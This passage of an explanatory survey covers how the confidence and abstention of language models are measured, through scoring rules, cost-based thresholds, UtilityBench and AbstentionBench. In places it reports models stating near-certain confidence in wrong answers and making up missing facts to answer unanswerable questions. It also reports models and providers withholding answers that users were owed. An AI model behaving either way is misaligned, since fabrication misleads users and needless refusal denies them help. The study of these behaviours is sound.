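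Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium are almost identical on the first three measures, but Llama's BAS is 1.71 lower. Both models give high confidence to many wrong answers, but Llama's confidence is close to 1 on more of them. The BAS penalty for a wrong answer is 1.4 points at a confidence of 0.90 and 8.2 points at the cap of 0.9999. ECE depends on the gap between confidence and outcome, which grows only from 0.90 to 1.00. If a model raised its confidence from 0.90 to 0.9999 on wrong answers to a quarter of the questions, its BAS would fall by 1.70, while its ECE would rise by only 0.025. Its AURC would not change if the answers kept the same ranking by confidence.

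In that example, the whole loss of 1.70 comes from thresholds above 0.90. A user with L = 3 would see the same wrong answers either way, but a user with L = 50 would now see wrong answers that the threshold used to filter out.

On AIME, the same two models again have similar ECEs (0.528 for Llama and 0.548 for Mistral Medium) but very different BAS scores (−3.81 and −1.42). This comparison is weaker evidence because Mistral Medium was also more accurate, solving 30.0% of the problems compared with Llama's 8.3%.

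A high BAS can come from accuracy alone. If a model has accuracy *a* and states *a* as its confidence in every answer, as B does, its BAS is *a* + (1 − *a*)ln(1 − *a*). GPT-4o answered 91.3% of MedQA questions correctly. The formula gives 0.70 for that accuracy, and GPT-4o's actual BAS was also 0.70. For users spread evenly over the thresholds, its stated confidence was therefore no more useful than a confidence of 0.913 on every answer.

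On MedQA, both ECE and BAS favor GPT-4o over Mistral Large, but Mistral Large seems to have had the more informative confidence. Its ECE was 0.111, against 0.035 for GPT-4o, and its BAS was lower, at 0.51. But it answered 75.3% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy a constant confidence would have given it a BAS of only 0.41. Its AURC was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for a random ranking, while GPT-4o's was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a random ranking. Phi-4's BAS was 0.39, lower than the 0.49 it would have scored with a constant confidence.

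### What better prompts and recalibration gained

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce five models' overconfidence on SimpleQA. The last column below applies the constant-confidence formula to each model's accuracy on the main benchmark.

| Model | BAS, ordinary prompt | BAS, three candidate answers | BAS after isotonic regression | BAS of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
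| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Asking for three candidates gave the best BAS of the four prompting methods for every model. Having the model rate its answer in a second step was less reliable. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score to −0.94 but left Phi-4 at −3.60, and combining it with the three candidates was worse than using the candidates alone. Grok-3 Mini scored 2.11 higher than Llama with the ordinary prompt but 0.25 lower with three candidates, so a ranking of models by stated confidence may hold only for the prompt used.

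Isotonic regression raised BAS to at least zero, which no prompt did, and cut the ECE to 0.06 or less. But a model that always abstains would also score zero, and the recalibrated scores are about what a model would get by giving every answer the same confidence. Llama scored 0.024 after recalibration, and would have scored about 0.19 if its confidence had perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration removed the harm of acting on the confidence numbers but added very little useful coverage. A user with L = 1 has a threshold of 0.50, so a model that gives nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.2 would show that user almost no answers.

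In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage level with that of a perfect ranking and trace the shortfall to five sources, including ranking errors. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order rarely reduces those errors. Reducing them takes a method that can reorder the answers, such as the judge that Terven and colleagues trained.

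The twelve models are no longer the newest, but later ones can be just as overconfident. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had models read the record of an AI agent's work and estimate the chance that the agent had succeeded. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly, its BAS was −0.04 on software repairs, −2.48 on business workflows and −2.17 on a third set of long tasks. Judging an agent's work is a different task from rating one's own short answer, and possibly a harder one.

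One method tested in the same experiments resembles model B. Its confidence was the probability that a second model gave to the agent's final action. On software repairs its ECE was 0.10, close to the best method's 0.09, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most of its confidences were near the agents' success rate of 73%.

King and colleagues' own method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, has a model rate each one and multiplies the ratings. The best version had a BAS of 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14 on the three sets of tasks. Using the average success rate as the confidence for every task would have scored slightly higher, at 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The comparison is a little unfair because finding that rate requires grading some tasks, and the method doesn't. Still, most of the method's gain over direct questioning seems to come from getting the general level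 of confidence right.

### What BAS adds to the logarithmic score

BAS and the logarithmic score mostly agreed in Wu and colleagues' tests, so an evaluator needs some other reason to prefer BAS. Schervish's result provides a decision-theoretic derivation for every proper score, although Wu and colleagues' comparison of metrics lists such a derivation as unique to BAS. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirmed the result for the logarithmic score numerically, to four decimal places, in simulated betting.

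The real advantages of BAS are its meaningful zero and the credit it gives for right answers. The logarithmic score gives no such credit, so model D, which is right only one time in ten, does better on it than model A.

BAS is also the area under a curve of payoff against threshold, and the curve is more informative than the area. King and colleagues plot it for several methods. Where a curve is below zero, users with that threshold would do better to ignore the model. On business workflows, the payoff for one method that asked for a single overall confidence fell as low as −3.6 at strict thresholds, but the method did as well as the others at low thresholds.

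An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter can average over those alone. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Brier and logarithmic scores, in response to a complaint that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would consider. The same restriction works for BAS. The earlier model with 1,000 answers had a respectable BAS of 0.203, even though only half of the 20 answers it gave with 0.99 confidence were right. Averaged over thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99, where users see only those 20 answers, its payoff is −0.24 per question.

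### Choosing a measure

| Task | Rely mainly on | Do not rely on alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing confidence methods on the same answers | AUROC, and a proper score after recalibration | ECE |
| Comparing whole systems | Payoff at the known L, or BAS over the plausible thresholds | AUROC, Brier score |
| Setting a threshold | Error rates on separate graded questions | AUROC, AURC |
| Auditing a deployed adviser | Payoff and error rate on recent real questions | Any benchmark score |

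When two confidence methods rate the same answers, accuracy is equal, so AUROC compares their rankings directly. Recalibrating both methods on other questions before computing a proper score removes the errors that are easy to fix. If nobody will have graded answers to recalibrate with, the evaluator should compute the proper score from the original confidence ratings instead.

The two comparisons can favor different methods. When King and colleagues tested their method on software repairs by the agent Claude Code, it had a better ECE than asking a model directly (0.11 against 0.19) and a better BAS (0.34 against 0.25), but a worse AUROC (0.54 against 0.64). Their method is the better choice for a team with no graded tasks to recalibrate on. A team with several hundred might do better by recalibrating the direct answers, although King and colleagues report that their gains persist after temperature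 scaling, a simple form of recalibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. This objection is fair when users see the raw numbers. Where graded answers are available, however, the SimpleQA results suggest that AUROC is more useful, because a few dozen graded answers were enough to correct most of the calibration error, but even a thousand did not make the confidence useful.

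For whole systems, Flores and colleagues match the measure to the decision. If the threshold is known, they recommend net benefit, which is the payoff rule when the choice is between answering and abstaining. If the threshold is uncertain, they recommend a proper score averaged over the plausible thresholds. Ranking measures suit a fixed quota, as when a pharmacist has time to check only the 20 most doubtful answers each day. Traub and colleagues similarly keep selective risk for a system whose threshold is set and propose AUGRC for comparing systems before a threshold has been chosen.

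A confidence score with a good AUROC can still miss a strict error target. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to meet target error rates between 5% and 30% on one set of questions, then measured the actual error rates on another. They call the average absolute difference between target and actual rates the target calibration error. On biomedical questions, entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B could not bring errors down to 15% at any useful coverage, and the actual error rates were well above the strict targets.

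A high AUROC can hide ties among the most confident answers. For a Qwen model on trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844, but many right and wrong answers had an entropy of exactly zero, so no threshold could separate them. Adding a probe trained on graded answers usually helped, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. The target calibration error treats an error rate below the target the same as one above it, so anyone using it for high-stakes advice should also report how often the actual error rate exceeded the target.

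An audit of a deployed adviser should use questions from its actual users. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions, so good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration for a particular group of users. They also describe a check that does not require grading the model's answers. A question that takes two steps cannot be easier than its second step alone, so confidence should not fall when the model is given the answer to the first step. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 replies, a Qwen model failed this check on 31% of questions. Its stated confidence failed on only 4.9%, but mainly because it was close to 1 on nearly every question, so passing the check proves little.

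The auditor should also record whether the adviser answered or abstained, because it may answer when its stated confidence is low or abstain when it is high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measures stated confidence and the decision to abstain separately. Experts can answer some of the questions on which the adviser abstained, to show whether it could have helped. A sample of the adviser's answers can't show this because it leaves out those questions.

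Evaluations of AI abstention could borrow a set of measures from medicine. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures for programs that predict disease. They consider four essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across the relevant thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. For a language model, the last would show confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which is how Wu and colleagues found that Llama was nearly certain of some wrong answers. Reports on language models should also include accuracy, coverage and the prompt that produced the confidence.

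Developers currently publish much less. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose publishing a calibration score beside every benchmark result. If that score were ECE, a model like B would look perfect. Printing the model's BAS next to the BAS of a constant confidence would reveal the problem, because the two scores would be the same.

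## How the costs of errors and of silence set the threshold

The threshold t = L/(1 + L) assumes that abstaining costs nothing. But someone who asks about a drug interaction at midnight and gets no answer may have to wait until a pharmacy opens, and a company whose chatbot passes a question to a lawyer has to pay the lawyer. If each abstention costs C points (the deferral cost), abstaining scores −C instead of 0. Answering then pays when p − L(1 − p) is at least −C, which rearranges to

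p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

Three invented cases show how much this can matter:

| Question | L | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction, pharmacist on duty | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Drug interaction, pharmacy closed until morning | 9 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Which menu contains a software setting | 1 | 2 | −0.50 |

The threshold for the software question is −0.50, and no probability is that low, so the model should always answer. A wrong guess wastes a minute of the user's time in the wrong menu, while filing a support ticket takes longer, so even an answer that is sure to be wrong does less damage than silence.

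Each extra point of the deferral penalty C lowers the threshold by 1/(1 + L), so C matters most when the error penalty L is small. With L = 99, raising C from 0 to 5 only lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.94. The baseline also changes, because a program that never answers now scores −C per question.

This formula applies C to every abstention, including those that prevent a wrong answer. That is correct if C is the pharmacist's time. If C is the help the user missed, only abstentions that withhold a right answer should count. The average cost of abstaining is then pC, and the threshold becomes L/(1 + L + C), which stays above zero however large C is. The model would need at least 0.25 confidence to answer the software question.

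An organization can also use the rule to find the highest deferral cost it should accept. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates this break-even cost by dividing the savings from avoided errors by the share of cases sent to a person. It uses tabular data such as credit records, but the same arithmetic applies here. If 30% of the answers that a model would withhold are wrong and L = 9, giving those answers would score 0.7 − 2.7, or −2 points each on average. Withholding them is therefore better as long as C is below 2.

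### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule. Let B be how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H).

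The same rule applies to a language model, with "answer" in place of "treat" and "the answer is right" in place of "has the disease". Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains B = 1 + C and a wrong one loses H = L − C, which gives the threshold above, (L − C)/(1 + L).

Medical thresholds vary widely, and thresholds for chatbots should vary for the same reason. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

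Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added the option of running a test first. They calculated two thresholds, so that the doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests in between. A chatbot's equivalent of a test is a question to the user, such as which blood pressure tablets they take. The question is worth asking only if the reply could change whether the model answers or what it says.

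Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. The same mistake is easy to make with L, the harm a wrong answer does once the user has it. Someone who raises L because a model is often wrong about a subject counts those errors twice, since p already reflects them.

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare prediction models across many thresholds in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). At each threshold t, everyone whose predicted risk is at least t gets the treatment, and the evaluator calculates

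net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. Plotting net benefit against t gives the decision curve. The evaluator compares it with the curves for treating everyone and for treating no one.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses data from 740 men referred for a prostate biopsy, of whom 192 had cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. At that threshold, giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.259 − 0.741 × 0.25, or 0.074, which is as good as finding seven cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. The researchers thought most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, and across that range their statistical model did better than giving everyone or no one a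 biopsy.

The payoff for answering or abstaining uses the same weight. When abstaining is free, L equals t/(1 − t), so the average payoff is the share of all questions answered rightly minus t/(1 − t) times the share answered wrongly. With a deferral cost it becomes

(1 + C) × (share right − share wrong × t/(1 − t)) − C,

where t is now (L − C)/(1 + L). The part in the second pair of parentheses is the net benefit. If L and C are the same for every question, they can therefore affect which of two models comes out ahead only by changing t. People who disagree about both costs may still agree about the threshold.

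### A benchmark with a cost for each question

So far L has been the same for every question, but *UtilityBench*, released in October 2026, gives each of its 15,000 questions its own L. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing datasets on subjects including medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to abstain. A model earns 1 point for a right answer or for abstaining on an unanswerable question. It loses L points for a wrong answer and C points for abstaining on an answerable question, where C is 2 in the main results.

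To set L, the researchers showed language models 18,750 sets of four questions. In each set, the models chose the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model used these choices to estimate the ratios between the questions' L values. Because the choices give only ratios, the researchers fixed the scale by setting the median L at 2, citing evidence that people mind a loss about twice as much as they value an equal gain. The L values range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

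As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The rank correlation between their ordering and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Differences between sources, such as medical exams and trivia, don't fully explain this agreement. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high. People and models therefore agree to some extent about questions from the same source, but the test doesn't measure how closely.

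The benchmark's main measure, UtilityAUC, adapts the risk-coverage curve to these payoffs. The evaluator replaces the less confident responses with abstentions and plots the average payoff over all questions against the share of responses kept. UtilityAUC is the area under this curve, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. If a model gets both a date and a dose wrong, its UtilityAUC is lower when it is more confident about the dose than the date, whereas its AURC is the same either way.

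The researchers tested 20 models, including these seven:

| Model | Right, of answerable questions | Abstained, of unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
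| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got more of the answerable questions right than any other model but came 14th on UtilityAUC, because it also answered many questions that had no answer. Across the 20 models, UtilityAUC has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and 0.18 with accuracy on answerable ones. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how often models abstain on unanswerable questions, which are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this benchmark.

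The main comparison is also a weak test of how well models rank their answers, because it scores every answer 1 and every abstention 0. On a subset of 3,000 questions, the researchers asked five models to state their confidence and ranked the responses by that instead. UtilityAUC rose by between 0.03 and 0.07.

When allowed to reason through a problem before replying, all four models tested got more answerable questions right, by 7 to 18 points, but abstained less on the unanswerable ones. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5 as its abstention rate on unanswerable questions dropped from 82% to 58%.

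The wording of the prompt made more difference. With no extra instruction, the same four models answered more than 70% of all the questions. A hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, and otherwise to say they could not answer, raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to consider the consequences of a wrong answer, and to be more cautious when these were serious, raised it by 0.14 for DeepSeek, slightly more than the hint did, and by 0.10 for MiMo, but by only about 0.01 or less for Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models had to estimate the costs themselves, so Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna may have misjudged the costs or failed to act on them.

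### What a deferral cost of 2 implies

The lowest L in the benchmark is 0.0708. With C = 2, the threshold for that question is (0.0708 − 2)/1.0708, or −1.80. Because the median L is also 2, the threshold is zero or below for half of the questions. A model that knew such a question had an answer should attempt it, however unsure it was. One such question describes two drinks as cocktails and asks what kind of drink they both are. Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained and lost 2 points, although it would have lost only 1.07 for a wrong answer.

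In practice, a model may not know whether a question has an answer. If both possibilities are equally likely, abstaining earns 1 point half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average of −0.5. For a question with the median L, the threshold is then 0.50 instead of 0. Since half of such questions have no answer, the model's chance of being right is also at most 0.50.

The researchers justify C as the cost of the extra work created when a user who got no answer contacts customer support. But a user who finds out that an answer was wrong may contact support too, and the benchmark doesn't add that cost to L. If it did, a wrong answer would be better than silence on far fewer questions.

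UtilityAUC can also make constant abstention look good. Given the mean and median of L, a program that abstained on every question would score at least 0.70, higher than three of the 20 models. Its score is this high because the bottom of the scale is a system that gets every costly question wrong and is most confident about the worst errors. Always abstaining is far better than that, although it helps no one with an answerable question. Publishing this program's score alongside the models' scores would make the models' scores easier to interpret.

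The researchers recalculated the ranking with C between 0 and 64. It changed little between 0.5 and 4, more noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which abstains often, was near the top when C was 0 and fell as C rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol moved up. The researchers kept the median L at 2 throughout, but that choice also affects the thresholds. For example, a question about when evidence is hearsay has an L of 4.77 and a threshold of 0.48. With a median of 20, its threshold would be 0.94.

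### Can models supply the costs?

A correlation of 0.71 suggests that models can roughly rank errors by seriousness, but a threshold depends on the size of L. The benchmark's model judges put the cost of recommending the wrong drug for a woman with hand tremors at 14.56, about three times the cost of a wrong definition of hearsay. It is hard to say whether that ratio should be 3 or 30. If abstaining has a cost of zero and the hearsay cost stays the same, increasing the ratio from 3 to 30 raises the threshold for the drug question from 0.94 to 0.99.

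Models do worse when asked for absolute scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which model judges were consistent with themselves but hardly agreed with one another (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the severity of harm in 100 counseling dialogues, and two experts judged whether each was harmful. The model's ratings matched the experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but agreement was only fair after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

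Errors in these judgments may also lean in one direction. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations with clinicians' ratings. In the most common kind of disagreement, GPT-4o gave a rating of high potential for harm where a clinician gave a rating of best practice. A system that used such a judge to set its costs would abstain too often.

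Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were accurate (kappa 0.86) but much less on the severity of harm (kappa 0.37).

People may find it easier to choose between outcomes than to name a number. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That puts the threshold at 10% and makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Similarly, a pharmacist could say how many right answers they would give up to prevent one wrong one. If the number is nine and abstaining carries no penalty, L is 9. Models could then help sort thousands of questions into groups, and the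 pharmacist would set L for a few questions in each.

### Whose costs count

The pharmacist and the patient may assign different values to L. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the treatment threshold, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the probability of disease needed to make treatment worthwhile. A single threshold for all users of a chatbot will be too cautious for some and too bold for others.

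People also disagree about whether silence does harm. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked small language models about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two raters scored 128 replies but agreed poorly on which were harmful (kappa 0.22). Nearly all their disagreements were about unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to someone describing an emergency. One rater counted failing to tell a person to get urgent help as harm, while the other looked only for harmful content and so, in effect, treated silence as harmless. The researchers adopted the first view for emergencies but acknowledge that both are defensible.

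Liability law affects the costs that a chatbot's provider faces. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would make providers liable for injuries from using their chatbots even if they had taken all reasonable care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a lawsuit already under way, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Someone who delays care because a chatbot gave no answer has no bad advice to present in court.

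A provider can abstain too often when it pays for all of the harm from errors but gets only a small part of the benefit from right answers. Suppose a user gains 1 point from a right answer, loses 9 from a wrong one and loses 4 from silence, so the user's threshold is 0.50. The provider earns 0.2 points in fees from a right answer, pays the full 9 points in damages for a wrong one and loses 0.1 points in goodwill by abstaining, so its threshold is (9 − 0.1)/(9 + 0.2), or 0.97. When the model has an 80% chance of being right, the user would be 3 points better off on average with an answer, but the provider does better by withholding it.

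Too little liability has the opposite effect. If the provider in this example paid only 1% of the harm, its threshold would be slightly below zero, so it would answer every question. Evaluators should therefore ask whose costs a published threshold reflects, particularly when the provider chose it.

Some harm falls on people who are neither users nor providers. In one of Gabriel and colleagues' questions, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment, which normally lasts six months. Stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance, and a resistant infection can spread to others. An L based only on the patient's own health would therefore be too low. But the patient might also stop treatment for lack of an answer, so counting harm to others raises C as well and does not necessarily raise the threshold.

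### Reporting results when the costs are disputed

An evaluator can compare models without settling these disputes. Suppose the people affected agree only that L is between 4 and 19 and C is between 0 and 1. The threshold then ranges from 0.60 (L = 4, C = 1) to 0.95 (L = 19, C = 0), and the evaluator can publish each model's net benefit across that range. If one model is ahead throughout, the dispute doesn't affect the choice. If the curves cross, users need to know only whether their threshold is above or below the crossing.

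The range of thresholds has to be reasonable because it can change which model scores best. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, to help decide who should take tamoxifen to prevent it. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk must be to justify the drug, and have proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst logarithmic score over all thresholds, 0.193 compared with about 0.156 for the others, but the best score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.0123 compared with 0.0153. Evaluators should state their range and the reasons for it before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that favors their own model.

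Testing at a single threshold can also be misleading when the test is small. In the ten-question example, model A matches or beats model B at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.80. Above 0.80 and up to 0.85, A falls behind because it still gives its wrong answer to question 4 and has fewer right answers to offset it. Above 0.85 and up to 0.95, A is ahead again. At 0.83, B answers nothing but still scores higher than A, so an evaluator who tested only that threshold would have chosen B.

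## Whether models notice questions they cannot answer

A question is unanswerable if it rests on a false premise, leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, or concerns something nobody knows. For example, "When did the US drug regulator ban paracetamol?" has no answer, because the regulator never banned it. The question "In which month did the US drug regulator approve paracetamol for intravenous use?" is answerable. A model may be unable to give the answer, but a reference book or a better model could.

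Risk-coverage curves and scoring rules work better for questions that have a right answer than for questions with a false premise. They compare confidence with p, the chance that an answer is right. When the premise is false, p is zero for every model, so the result depends heavily on how many such questions the evaluator put in the test. If a fifth of the questions have no answer, selective risk at full coverage is at least 20%, however much the model knows. These methods also have no category for the best replies, which correct the premise. "It never banned paracetamol" is true and useful, but it is neither a right answer to the question as asked nor an abstention.

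A model's confidence in its answer does little to show whether it got an answerable question wrong or the question had no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Confidence was higher for right answers than for the rest, but it barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold would therefore withhold the two at similar rates, which offers some protection, but the system could not use it to decide whether to look something up or challenge the question.

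Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes unanswerable questions by recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. A model that always abstains has perfect recall, so it would get the top score on a test made only of unanswerable questions.

Including answerable questions in a test lowers the score of a program that always abstains, but only modestly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a test of 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. Always abstaining would give a precision of 0.447 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.62. A model that caught 45% of the unanswerable questions and never abstained needlessly would get the same F1.

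Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 4% of answerable ones. Its precision is 95% if half the questions are unanswerable, but 48% if only one in twenty is. Evaluators should therefore also publish the rate of abstention on answerable questions, here 4%, which doesn't depend on that share.

### AbstentionBench

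The broadest test of this kind comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets, most of them existing ones, and sorted the questions that call for abstention into six kinds:

| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Future events, unsolved problems |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
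| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Current affairs |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's viewpoint | Moral dilemmas |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a needed fact | A math problem cut down to its last sentence |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | A question that doesn't name the country it is about |

They tested 20 models, including these eight:

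| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B trained to reason) | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason) | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Even the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, answered 29% of the questions on which it should have abstained. Size hardly affected recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. A Llama model with fifty times as many parameters as a smaller one gained only 0.02. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models seldom abstained needlessly. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. An instruction describing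 when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision.

### Disputed labels and generous judges

People can disagree about whether a question deserves an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues left out one dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered. They also left out a set of what-if questions because speculating may be a good response. They kept the moral dilemmas, although an adviser that takes a side isn't clearly wrong.

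Some labels also go out of date as newer models are trained. One dataset labels a question unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. A model trained in 2026 may give the new answer, and the benchmark would count that correct reply as a failure to abstain. In any case, these questions have answers, so they belong with the unknown questions rather than the unanswerable ones.

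A further problem is deciding whether a reply is an abstention. AbstentionBench uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge this, and defines abstention broadly. A reply can count if it expresses enough uncertainty, covers several interpretations, or gives an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. Many of the replies counted as abstentions are therefore hedged answers, such as "Probably 40 mg, but check with your vet".

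The researchers labeled 300 replies from two models by hand, using half to develop the judge and half to test it. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 14% of the replies it flagged were not abstentions. GPT-4o was about as accurate a judge (89%) but stricter. It found 77% of the abstentions, and 4% of the replies it flagged were not abstentions. At those rates, GPT-4o would have counted about a sixth fewer abstentions in the same replies, so a difference of two or three points in recall between models means little. The judge's instructions also include the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a note that the label may be wrong. The label could still influence the judge in close cases and make both recall and precision look better.

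Qwen2.5 32B scored much lower on a stricter test than on AbstentionBench. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering questions from documents, reports how often models said they did not know when they had no relevant text. Qwen2.5 32B did so on 23.7% of 97 questions and frequently made up an answer to the others, while Claude 4.5 Haiku said it did not know on 79.4%. The two tests also use different questions, so the stricter count may explain only part of the gap.

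Underspecified questions were harder still. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.34 on them and 0.78 on answerable questions. The competition's organizers had also found that models tended to pick one plausible reading and answer it, even when prompted to ask for more information.

### Why training for reasoning can make abstention worse

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at spotting missing facts than the models they were built from. Recall fell by 20 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill and by 28 for s1.1, which averages to the paper's headline figure of 24%. Recall fell even in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The models often made up the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

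Other results in the study suggest that the damage depends on the training. OpenAI's o1 also reasons before answering, and its recall of 0.66 was only slightly below GPT-4o's 0.69, though the two may differ in other ways. In the Tülu 3 series, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered recall by only 0.01 to 0.02. The test may have added to the larger drops, because the researchers ended the reasoning of s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill by inserting the words "Final Answer", which may have led the models to give a definite answer.

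More reasoning did not help s1.1 abstain. Raising its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy, but abstention recall stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed. Four newer models showed the same weakness in *UtilityBench*. The title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests one possible remedy.

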